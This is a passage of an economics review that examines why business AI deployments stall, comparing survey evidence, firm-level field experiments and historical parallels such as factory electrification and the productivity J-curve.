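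The diagnosis also suits its authors' interests. NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) builds infrastructure for AI agents. According to Wiblin, the four authors are an MIT professor and a postdoctoral researcher who work on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager who works on agents, and the founder of an agent startup. The paper recommends agents with memory and names NANDA among the frameworks that will supply them. Kahn had raised the same concern in August 2025 but saw no sign that these interests had skewed the results. The acknowledgments describe what NANDA does, but no statement warns of a conflict of interest. The authors' interest in agents is more likely to have affected the explanation than the count of failures, because a high failure rate would also have benefited many other sellers, including those offering training or consulting.

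*The GenAI Divide* mainly supports the technology-deficit account, despite the press coverage. Its main criticism is of the tools, and the strongest evidence for that criticism is that workers who liked AI avoided the AI their employers had bought. This evidence is weak, and it applies to products from 2024 and early 2025, most of which did not yet have even the saved notes and preferences that vendors call memory, which fall short of continual learning. The paper also gives some support to the organizational-learning account of why results vary between firms. Firms with more than $100 million in revenue ran the most pilots but moved the smallest share of them to full use, and the move took them nine months or longer. The best mid-sized firms took 90 days, but this compares only the best mid-sized firms with all the large ones.

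### Nine in ten executives see no effect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers worked with the Bank of England, the Bundesbank, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and Macquarie University. Central banks can reach executives who would ignore a consultant's questionnaire. The American and British organizers confirmed each participant's job by telephone and paid them nothing, which helps keep out impostors. In paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups, impostors may make up as many as 80% of respondents.

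Of these firms, 69% used AI, most often to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. In a U.S. Census Bureau survey supplement collected between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses also reported no change in employment from AI, compared with 94.6% two years earlier (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

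These figures are not failure rates. About 31% of the firms in the four countries did not use AI and were unlikely to report an effect from it. If all the firms that reported a productivity effect were users, about 16% of users saw one (11 out of 69). The other 84% include firms where one department drafts emails with a chatbot and firms with an expensive system that nobody uses. The three-year window began around ChatGPT's release, but a firm that started using AI in mid-2025 had only a few months to see a result.

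Sales per employee can also miss a real gain. Suppose a claims department saves two hours per person each week and uses the time to answer letters more carefully. If the insurer sells the same number of policies with the same staff, its sales per employee do not change. The deployment would count as stalled because it has no measurable return, even though the tool works and the staff have learned to use it.

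The same executives expected AI to have much larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues did not find out whether the executives expected these gains to come from better models or from their own firms getting better at using them. AI use was more common in larger, more productive and better-paying firms, and less common in older firms and those with older directors. Settled routines could explain the age pattern, but so could the fact that young firms cluster in industries such as software, where AI is more useful.

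### Small budgets and late revenue

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, at American companies near the end of 2025. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000. Per employee, this was $357 at small firms and $258 at large ones. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription costs $240 a year, so a typical large firm planned to spend roughly the price of one subscription per employee.

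Most of this money goes on subscriptions, services and training, which made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. Baslandze and colleagues used a standard formula to work out how much of the expected productivity gain came from equipment and other capital:

growth in revenue per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + everything else

Here α is capital's share of income, about 0.3 for most service firms. If AI investment raises capital per worker by 1%, it adds about 0.3% to revenue per worker. Capital accounted for only about 15% of the gain that executives attributed to AI. In the 1990s, when companies were buying their own computers, capital accounted for about half of the growth in labor productivity.

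Low spending fits the organizational-learning explanation. If returns depend on redesigning work, retraining people and cleaning up data, a firm that buys little more than subscriptions should see little change. But a firm that had tried the tools and found them weak would also spend little. The budgets also leave out the time employees spend experimenting, which may be worth more than the budgeted amount.

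When asked directly, the executives said that AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. But their separate answers about revenue and employment implied an average gain of only 0.6%. Their expectations for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues think the reported and implied gains differ because AI speeds up tasks before the revenue arrives. They point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 nearly match the implied gains for 2026.

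This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same executives forecast the 2026 figures. An executive who believes that AI has made staff 2% more productive will probably expect revenue to catch up. That belief could be wrong, as it was for the developers in METR's first trial, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Baslandze and colleagues also compare the delay to the productivity J-curve, but a J-curve starts with a fall, and the executives reported a small rise.

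The survey also casts doubt on the advice in *The GenAI Divide* that automating back-office work brings the best returns. In the American data, gains were associated with using AI to develop products and to reach or serve customers. Firms whose main aim was to reduce costs did not report reliably larger gains. The sample is larger, but these are also correlations in executives' own estimates, and measuring revenue per worker favors projects that bring in revenue.

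### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, even within the same year. The survey with the largest sample is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses and goes to 200,000 of them every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated averages by firm size from the same data. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Census data with figures from the consultancy McKinsey and the business payments company Ramp.

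| Source of the figure | Who it covers | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, via Willison | US businesses with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Ramp, via Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | September 2026 | 55.9% paid for an AI product |
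| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey, via Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | May and June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

One reason for the differences is that most American businesses are tiny, and unweighted figures count each one as much as a large company. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. A gap remains after weighting, since the Federal Reserve (2026) puts the employment-weighted rate at 78% in the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, which supplied the American answers in *Firm Data on AI*.

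The wording of the question also affects the reported adoption rate. The Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples, whereas the European Union's survey asks about eight specific technologies. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* suggests that the specific questions catch uses a general one misses. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share saying yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. The wording changed again in October 2026, to "Super Intelligence or SI", after an executive order, so later figures may not be comparable with the 24.6%.

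None of these rates measures stalls. They count a firm that ran three failed pilots and kept one chatbot as a user, and they don't distinguish a firm that gave up entirely from one that never tried. Use is also often narrow. In the Census study, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

McKinsey's data on AI agents come closer because they distinguish scaling agents up from trying them out. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents up, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. Much better models became available to everyone during that year, so if weak models had been the only obstacle, scaling should have risen in both groups. The difference suggests that something about large organizations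 helped them use the better models, though that could as easily be money or the kind of work they do as better learning. The result also contrasts with the finding from early 2025 that large firms were the worst at getting beyond pilots.

### The reasons people give

Explanations of why AI projects fail usually start with RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They gave five main causes: leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem, firms lacked the data to train a good model, teams chased new technology instead of solving a real problem, firms lacked the infrastructure to manage data and deploy models, and firms chose problems that were too hard for AI. The list is now mainly of historical interest. Training data was a major obstacle when companies built their own models, but a firm that buys a finished model can often do without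 it. AI can also handle much harder problems than it could at the time of the interviews. The interviewees were builders, who may be quicker to notice a manager's mistakes than their own.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries between August and September 2025. It asked them to estimate what percentage of their organization's AI experiments, "e.g., pilots, test cases, etc.", had moved into production, and 25% answered 40% or more. This much-repeated 25% is easy to misread as the share of pilots that reach production. The other three-quarters of respondents could include some whose organizations had moved 39% of their experiments into production, which most people would not call a poor record.

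Deloitte's press release replaced "experiments" with "pilots", which makes the result sound worse because a firm may run many quick tests it never meant to deploy. The same report has a separate 25% figure, the share of leaders who said AI was transforming their company, up from 12% a year earlier.

Deloitte surveyed only organizations that already had at least one AI system in daily use, so it left out firms where every project had stalled. This helps explain why 66% of its respondents said that AI was improving efficiency and productivity, while 89% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* saw no effect on sales per employee. Deloitte's respondents also had a direct role in their companies' AI projects, which may have made them reluctant to report that those projects had achieved nothing.

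Companies in Deloitte's survey named insufficient worker skills as the biggest barrier to fitting AI into existing work. But 84% had not redesigned jobs around AI, and 37% had changed their processes little or not at all. In Argyris and Schön's terms, teaching staff to use a tool inside an unchanged process is single-loop learning, while redesigning the work, as Deloitte advises, is closer to double-loop learning. Deloitte's explanation of why pilots stall includes both organizational and technological problems. Integration can stretch a three-month project to 18 months, and a model that was accurate in the pilot may fail on unusual cases at scale.

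Firms that never started give different reasons. In the Census data, nearly 82% of the smallest firms that gave a reason for not using AI said it was not applicable to their business, according to JBizNews (2026). A roofing company that says this may be right, or it may have overlooked that a chatbot could write its quotes. Absorptive capacity begins with recognizing the value of outside knowledge, and a company that overlooked this use would have failed at that step. Among the firms in the American executive survey that had not invested in AI, the top reasons were immature technology, an untrained workforce, privacy and uncertainty about what AI can do. These answers concern decisions not to try AI, and the obstacles that stop a pilot halfway may be different.

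### Why a diagnosis is not a cause

Executives can usually tell whether a project ended. To know why, they would need to know how it would have gone with a better model or in a better-run firm, which nobody inside the firm has seen. Some evidence suggests that stated reasons are a poor guide. According to TechInformed, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared businesses' answers with what later happened in their industries. By late 2025 businesses could predict their own AI use well. Just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match the results.

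How a survey divides its answer options can also determine which barrier ranks first. Suppose 100 executives each choose one main barrier, and 60 blame the tool while 40 blame their staff's skills. If the survey splits the tool's faults into accuracy, memory and reliability, and the 60 divide evenly among them, each fault gets 20 votes. Skills then rank first with 40, although most of the executives blamed the technology.

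Many of those who publish explanations for stalled deployments also sell a remedy. NANDA's researchers found a need for agents with memory, Deloitte found a need to redesign jobs and build governance, and the head of a coaching company found a need for better leaders. Any of them may be right, and people often go into a business because they believe in the problem it solves. The Census Bureau and the central banks have the best samples and no such product to sell, but their published results mostly cover use and effects, with much less on why deployments stall.

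The most common diagnosis, poor integration, fits both explanations. Suppose an insurer's drafting tool writes bad letters because it cannot see a customer's claims history, which is stored in a twenty-year-old program. The failure looks organizational because the insurer could have paid someone to connect the two. But it also looks technical, because a new employee would open the old program and read the screen, and an AI system that could do this reliably would need no connection. An executive who ticks "poor integration" on a survey would be describing the problem correctly, but the answer would not show which explanation is right.

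A better question is whether a competent temporary worker, given the same access as the tool and a day of instruction, could have done the job. If so, the system lacked an ability the work requires, even if building a connection was the cheapest fix. If the worker would also have failed, because nobody could explain which records were reliable, the insurer had a problem that a better model might not solve.

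Researchers could also ask firms about events instead of opinions: which model a firm piloted, when it stopped the pilot, whether it tried again, and what it had changed by then. A firm that replaced only the model can report whether the tool then worked, and its answer doesn't depend on anyone's theory of why the first attempt failed.

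## Field experiments inside firms

A firm that switches to a better model and redesigns its work in the same year cannot tell which change helped. Researchers can separate the two by picking firms or employees at random, changing one thing for them and comparing them with the rest. Because the choice is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including qualities nobody measured. The main experiments with generative AI inside firms ran between 2023 and late 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. The size of the gains is therefore out of date, but the experiments still show where the gains came from.

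### 515 startups with the same tools

The startup experiment in *Mapping AI into Production* began in September 2025 in an online accelerator at the business school INSEAD. Every startup received about $25,000 in credits and tools from Google Cloud, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Manus AI, plus three hours of technical training a week, according to Buteau in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. About half had already launched a product, and a third had revenue. The median team had four people, according to Nielsen in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*.

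The groups differed only in a weekly 60-minute workshop. The 260 control startups studied standard lessons in entrepreneurship, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea cheaply. The 255 treated startups studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI. One of these, FazeShift, collects unpaid invoices, a job in which clerks traditionally moved data between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website in eight steps. FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people to handle only the exceptions. Another, the presentation company Gamma, reorganized so that one product manager could release features that had previously needed a team. It also had to start testing whether the AI's changes improved the product.

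Founders learned from the cases why speeding up one task often changes little. In Nielsen's example, a process has ten steps of equal length. If AI doubles the speed of one, the whole process still takes 95% as long.

| Measure over ten weeks | Control group | Treated group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 6.1 | 8.8 | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | – | – | 12% more |
| Startups with a launched product | – | – | 4.7 points more |
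| Startups with paying customers | about 61% | about 72% | 11 points (18%) more |
| Revenue | – | – | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital that founders sought | about $557,000 | about $337,000 | 39.5% less |

The levels for customers and capital follow from the reported differences. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The treated group's extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy, on internal tasks such as building products and financial models. Treated founders held no more meetings with customers or investors than the others.

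Kim, Kim and Koning also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This isn't separate evidence, because 26% compounded over 2.7 extra uses multiplies revenue by 1.87, almost the same as the headline figure. The estimate also assumes the workshops affected revenue only by increasing AI use. If the cases also taught founders something about pricing or when to start selling, the 26% is too high.

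### How firm the numbers are

The increase in paying customers is reasonably well supported. A simple calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19 percentage points. The same calculation for product launches gives an interval that includes zero, although adjusting for which startups had launched beforehand would narrow it.

Revenue is a weaker measure. Founders reported their own figures in weekly surveys, and the preregistration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The three primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the program. The paper appeared on 30 March 2026, before the six months were over, so it could not settle whether the treated startups lasted longer.

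The startups' revenue was also very uneven. According to thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a chart in the paper shows that 48.1% of control startups and 46.6% of treated startups had any revenue. Since only a third had revenue when they joined, the chart appears to describe them later in the program. If so, the treated group earned more because its startups with revenue earned more, not because more of them had revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers, unless some startups counted customers who had not yet paid.

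A few high earners can substantially change the measured effect. In a hypothetical trial with 250 startups in each group, suppose 240 startups in each group earn $500 on average. The other ten earn $18,000 each in the control group and $45,000 each in the treated group. Total revenue is then $300,000 in the control group and $570,000 in the treated group, or 1.9 times as much. If three of the high earners in each group had been assigned to the other group, the ratio would have been 1.28.

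The real gains were spread over more startups than in the invented example. They were largest at the 90th percentile and above, roughly the top 25 startups in each group, and Buteau reports smaller gains lower down. Even so, the 1.9 figure is a poor guide to how much a typical startup would gain. The registered plan was to cap financial figures at the 90th or 95th percentile to limit the influence of extreme values. In the invented example, a cap at the 95th percentile would remove the whole difference, because only 4% of the startups earn more than the rest.

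The 39.5% figure refers to the capital founders said they wanted to raise. One of the four case studies was Ranger, a software-testing company that sold a service done by hand, then automated the work and put off raising venture capital. Some treated founders may have asked for less because they needed less, and others because they had just heard that good companies wait to raise money.

The researchers did not measure the quality of the work either. One startup used the agent Manus as a clinical affairs specialist to draft plans for medical trials, and thinkingaides worries that nobody with the right expertise checked them for misread regulations. The best agents of the time failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so errors in work like this were likely. A startup could easily gain customers for ten weeks before such an error harmed it.

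### Information or learning

Kim, Kim and Koning treat the mapping problem as a search problem. Two firms with the same tools, training and budget can get different returns if one looks more widely for places to use the tools. Their result supports the organizational-learning account, but it is less clear that the treatment made the startups learn.

The workshops and case studies arguably only passed on information. The workshops took an hour a week, and the case studies would fit in a booklet. If firms stall because they haven't seen enough examples, the remedy requires few resources and the problem should shrink as examples circulate.

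The treated founders could not simply copy what they saw. A company that sends out repair crews cannot learn how to run its office from FazeShift's method for unpaid invoices. One such startup in the experiment replaced the work of a dispatcher, a bookkeeper, a scheduler and a collections clerk with a sequence of AI modules, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The workshops gave its founders the idea of looking at their own operations, but they had to examine and change those operations themselves, which is the kind of learning that matters for a stalled deployment.

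The theory of absorptive capacity also predicts that outside information should help most where people already know something related, but in this experiment startups with technical founders gained no more than the others, and those that were further ahead at the start gained no more overall. Kim, Kim and Koning take this as evidence that general management skill was not the obstacle. However, the accelerator had selected its startups and was teaching all of them the technology for three hours a week, so most of them must have had at least some capacity to absorb the lessons.

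An experiment with a wider range of businesses found the opposite. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Owners who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones may be worse off with more of them, though a model that gave fewer bad suggestions would do less harm.

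According to the registration, the treatment workshops in the startup experiment also urged founders to apply AI across the company. The founders then listed their uses of AI every week, and people who are told to find uses will probably list them more thoroughly. Reviewers removed invalid and repeated entries, but they could not add uses that control founders forgot to mention. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect more complete reporting, though that would not explain the extra customers.

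The control group's lessons, which taught founders to test an idea before committing to it, may also have delayed their sales. If so, part of the revenue gap in the ten-week window reflects the control group's caution and might close within a year.

### From four people to four thousand

Kim, Kim and Koning warn that their findings may not carry over to established firms, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, also cautions against treating them as a forecast for such firms. Four founders can reorganize their work over a weekend, but the same change at an insurer would involve several departments and disrupt routines that also determine who controls what.

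*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native startups were 25% smaller and had flatter hierarchies, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Because this was not an experiment, the differences may instead reflect investors backing a different kind of founder. But if an established firm had to become smaller and flatter in the same way to get the same gains, it would need the cooperation of many people whose jobs it was about to cut.

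Evidence from an earlier kind of AI also suggests that older businesses have more trouble adopting it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data for 2017 and 2021 to study industrial AI in American manufacturing, and found that short-term losses after adoption fell mostly on older businesses. According to MIT Sloan, these businesses struggled to maintain basic practices such as tracking production targets. Generative AI is easier to try out than an automated production line, so the losses from adopting it may be smaller.

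Large firms have some advantages. An insurer has hundreds of processes to search and can pay people to do it, while a company of four has only a few. Nielsen also points out that the startups gained by producing more internally, which is most valuable to a firm with more demand than it can handle, such as an insurer with a backlog of claims. Many startups don't have that much demand.

Every startup in the experiment had joined a program called the AI Founder Sprint, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people don't want the technology. It tested only the part of the organizational-learning account that concerns knowledge.

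### Seven workflows at an online retailer

An online retailer got gains from generative AI without reorganizing in this way. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) reports experiments in which the retailer added the technology to seven workflows across the customer's journey, over six months in 2023 and 2024. For each workflow, it used the AI version for randomly chosen customers or products and the old version for the rest. Prices and other inputs stayed the same, so a rise in sales meant higher productivity.

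The effect of AI on sales ranged from zero to 16.3% across seven workflows. Sales rose in four of them, and the largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Sales rose mainly because a larger share of visitors made a purchase. The size of the effect depended on what the AI replaced. Smaller, newer sellers on the site and less experienced shoppers gained the most.

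This supports the technology-deficit account in one respect, because a tool that fits the task can produce gains immediately, without changing anyone's job. The same organization also got 16.3% from one workflow and nothing from another, so some of the spread between firms may only reflect which workflows each happened to try.

But the retailer had already solved much of the mapping problem. It had picked seven places to put AI and could test each one on a random sample of customers, which most firms can't do. If it had tried only one workflow, chosen at random, it would have had a three in seven chance of missing a gain in sales. With three workflows chosen at random, the chance would have been about 3%. A firm without a way to test might also have kept a workflow that did nothing, or scrapped one that worked.

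### Email and meetings

Office work is harder to improve one piece at a time, because much of it involves other people. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, studied this in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They randomly chose which of more than 7,000 employees at 66 firms got Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, during its first year on the market.

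Employees who used the AI tool spent about two hours a week less on email in the second half of the six-month trial, and they worked less outside normal hours. An early version of the paper estimated the email saving at three hours. That version also reported signs that users finished documents somewhat faster, but no significant change in the time they spent in meetings. The later version reported no detectable shift in the amount or kind of work people did.

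An employee can let Copilot summarize a long email thread without asking anyone, but can't cut a weekly meeting from an hour to half an hour unless the other people in it agree, and in this trial many colleagues didn't have the tool. The organizational-learning account predicts this pattern of gains stopping where work needs coordination, but a weak tool could also produce it. The Copilot of 2023 and 2024 could summarize a meeting but could not attend one and settle a question, so it gave teams less reason to reorganize.

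Two hours are about 5% of a working week, but if employees use the time to go home earlier, the saving will not show up in the firm's accounts.

A smaller trial of 316 employees in 42 teams found that an AI tool loaded with the firm's own knowledge changed how people worked together, according to *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), from the podcast HCL Review. Employees with access became more central in their colleagues' networks for sharing knowledge. Specialists became more sought after, while generalists gained more in productivity. Loading a firm's knowledge into the tool both changes the technology and draws on the organization, so the trial cannot show which made the difference.

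Experiments can also make a tool look more useful than it will be in an ordinary office. As Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, economists often tell participants to use the tool and train them for the task, whereas most employees get neither. The Copilot trial is closer to ordinary conditions, because people were free to ignore the tool, and about a fifth did.

### A working day at Procter & Gamble

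*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that varied both access to AI and how people were organized. Professionals spent a day developing a product idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

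*The Cybernetic Teammate*, in the June 2026 version covering 791 professionals, reports that people working alone with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers leaned toward technical ideas and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. The AI supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from another department would have brought, so better technology can make up for a missing connection between departments.

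AI helped people come up with better ideas more than it helped them choose among ideas. The best proposals were good enough to enter the company's pipeline, but the experiment ended at the end of the day, before the slow part of product development.

### Changing the model and the organization at once

In the startup experiment, teaching firms where to use a tool made them more successful with the same technology, so some of the spread between firms must come from differences in this knowledge. But the best startups gained the most, which would widen the gap between them and the rest. If a lack of examples were the main thing holding weaker firms back, giving everyone examples should have narrowed that gap. Most of the difference between startups probably came from something the workshops did not supply, such as a better product or luck.

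None of these experiments shows how much a better AI model would have helped, or whether it would have helped reorganized firms more. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect larger gains in reorganized firms. They treat production as a series of steps and let AI take over adjacent steps as an unbroken chain. Improvements in the AI then raise productivity unevenly rather than in proportion.

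Suppose processing an invoice by hand takes eight steps of five minutes each. In the old arrangement, AI does one step, and an employee spends a minute checking it and redoes it if it is wrong. In the new arrangement, AI does all eight steps, and an employee spends three minutes checking the result and redoes the whole invoice if any step is wrong.

| Minutes of work per invoice | Model gets 90% of steps right | Model gets 99% of steps right |
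|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| New arrangement | 25.8 | 6.1 |

The better model alone saves less than half a minute, reorganizing alone saves about 11 minutes, and doing both saves 30. An experiment that varied only the model in unreorganized firms would suggest that model quality hardly matters, and one that varied only the organization would miss two-thirds of the possible gain.

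To measure all four combinations of model and organization, researchers would have to randomize both together, which they have not done for practical reasons. The statistical uncertainty about whether two changes reinforce each other is twice as large as for one change alone, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many firms, or about 2,000 startups instead of 515. Firms assigned the weaker model could also buy the better one for the price of a subscription. And researchers can assign a workshop but not a reorganization, which each firm has to carry out itself.

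There are too few large companies to split into four groups. Researchers can randomize employees within one company, as in the Copilot trial, but those employees share the same managers and procedures.

The registered trial *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance* varies the technology in a way the startup experiment did not, giving some teams of founders full access to AI agents and others only basic assistance. But the access lasts only for a two-day hackathon, which is enough time to build a prototype and too little to reorganize a company.

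## What happens to firms over time

The experiments with startups and office workers ended within weeks or months, before an established company could have rebuilt its work around a new tool. Researchers have to follow firms for years to see the effects of rebuilding. Their longest record of a comparable change is of the adoption of the electric motor.

### Factories and the electric motor

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published "The Dynamo and the Computer", a paper on why computers had done so little for measured productivity. He pointed out that electricity had started just as slowly. The light bulb dates from 1879, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to the later essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

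A steam-powered factory ran from a single large engine. Owners stacked several floors around it, and drive belts carried power to the machines, all at the same speed, according to the history website HNN's summary of David's paper. Many owners who bought electric motors at first kept this arrangement, using a "group drive" in which one motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. David and Wright (1999) write in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners often just added the motors to their existing equipment.

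The larger gains came with the "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could shut down while the others kept running. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the extra output from the same capital and labor mattered more than the energy saved. Output in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year relative to capital and labor for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

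This history is often cited in support of the organizational-learning account, because factories had motors for decades before they had the buildings and layouts to use them well. But the technology was also poor for much of that time. Utilities' rates fell substantially only after 1914–1917, once large central power stations and longer transmission networks had made electricity cheaper to supply. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. A proponent of the technology-deficit account would say that factories were waiting for cheap, dependable power.

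David and Wright think that supply explains only part of the delay. Many owners had water- or steam-driven plants that still worked, and replacing them would not have paid. An owner could understand the unit drive and still be right to wait until the old building wore out. This is not a competency trap, because the owner has not misjudged the new method.

The timing of the gains fits both accounts. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the same decade, which suggests a shared cause. Candidates include cheap power, heavy investment in new plants and the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped push hourly wages 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. But industries that had electrified more also tended to get more out of their capital. David later argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* that economists should stop treating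 the explanations for disappointing productivity as rivals, because the change to a new general-purpose technology tends to produce all the effects at once.

An insurer with a sound claims system from 2005 is like the owner of a sound steam-powered factory. It can cheaply add a language model at one step, but replacing the whole system may not pay off for years. Software is quicker to replace than a factory, though, so the forty years that electricity took is a poor guide to how long AI will take.

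### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this history into a model. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends staff time on training, new procedures and software fixes. These are investments because their benefits last for years, but they rarely appear on a balance sheet or in official statistics. Measured productivity therefore falls while the firm is making them and rises later, when they produce returns.

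Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year, or $10 million in total. In the first year, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the process around a new tool. Measured output drops to $9 million, and productivity falls 10%. If statisticians counted the new process as output, valued at its $1 million cost, they would see no fall. From the second year, the same 100 people produce $10.3 million a year, so measured productivity is 3% above where it started. The insurer recovers its $1 million during the fifth year.

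For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

- m is the full value of the investment that goes with each dollar of measured investment, including the hidden part.
- s is measured investment in the technology as a share of output.
- g_I is the growth rate of that investment.
- g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

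If m is 10, s is 2%, investment grows 12% a year and the capital stock grows 7%, official figures understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 2% while the capital stock still grows 7%, they overstate it by the same amount. The error is zero when the two growth rates are equal.

The error also disappears if m is 1, as it would be for a tool that needed no training or redesign. The depth of the dip therefore depends on the technology as well as the firm. An AI system that learned a workplace by itself would bring m closer to 1 and make the dip shallower.

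Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated hidden investment from stock prices, reasoning that investors pay for assets missing from a company's books. For software and hardware they assumed an m of about 10, based on an earlier study of computers and market value. On that assumption, the J-curve for hardware had started to turn upward, but the one for software, which began in the 1990s, was still deepening. Neither had returned to its starting level by 2017. The published version (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. A revised abstract of the working paper described the effects of AI as "small but growing".

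A weakness of the method is that it depends on investors valuing firms correctly. If they overpay for technology shares, the method counts the excess as hidden capital. Hidden investment also didn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004, though the prospect that it might was part of the theory's appeal. In the 2018 version, correcting for hidden investment increased the estimated slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points a year, because firms had also been making such investments before 2004.

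### Industrial AI in American plants

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve inside individual firms. Brynjolfsson co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test of his theory. The newest full version, from December 2025, uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants for 2021 and a second dataset on about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017.

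All of this AI predates ChatGPT. It consisted of systems such as machine vision that checks products for defects, software that predicts when equipment will fail, and AI-enabled robots. In 2021, 22.8% of plants used any AI, and about 8% of production relied on it. When asked what had prevented or delayed its use, 43% of plant managers named cost, 28% named the lack of a use for it, and 12% named a lack of expertise. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that plants with more structured management of production used more AI, but plants that had been more productive beforehand did not use more of it.

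Plants that use more AI produce more, but they are also larger and have more equipment. McElheran and colleagues tried three ways of separating the effect of AI from such differences. Each figure below is the change in productivity associated with one standard deviation more AI use, a typical difference between plants or firms.

| Method | What it compares | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|
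| Statistical controls | Plants in 2021, allowing for size, industry, equipment, IT and management | −1.33% |
| Change within firms | The same firms in 2012 and 2017, assuming none used AI in 2012 | About −2% |
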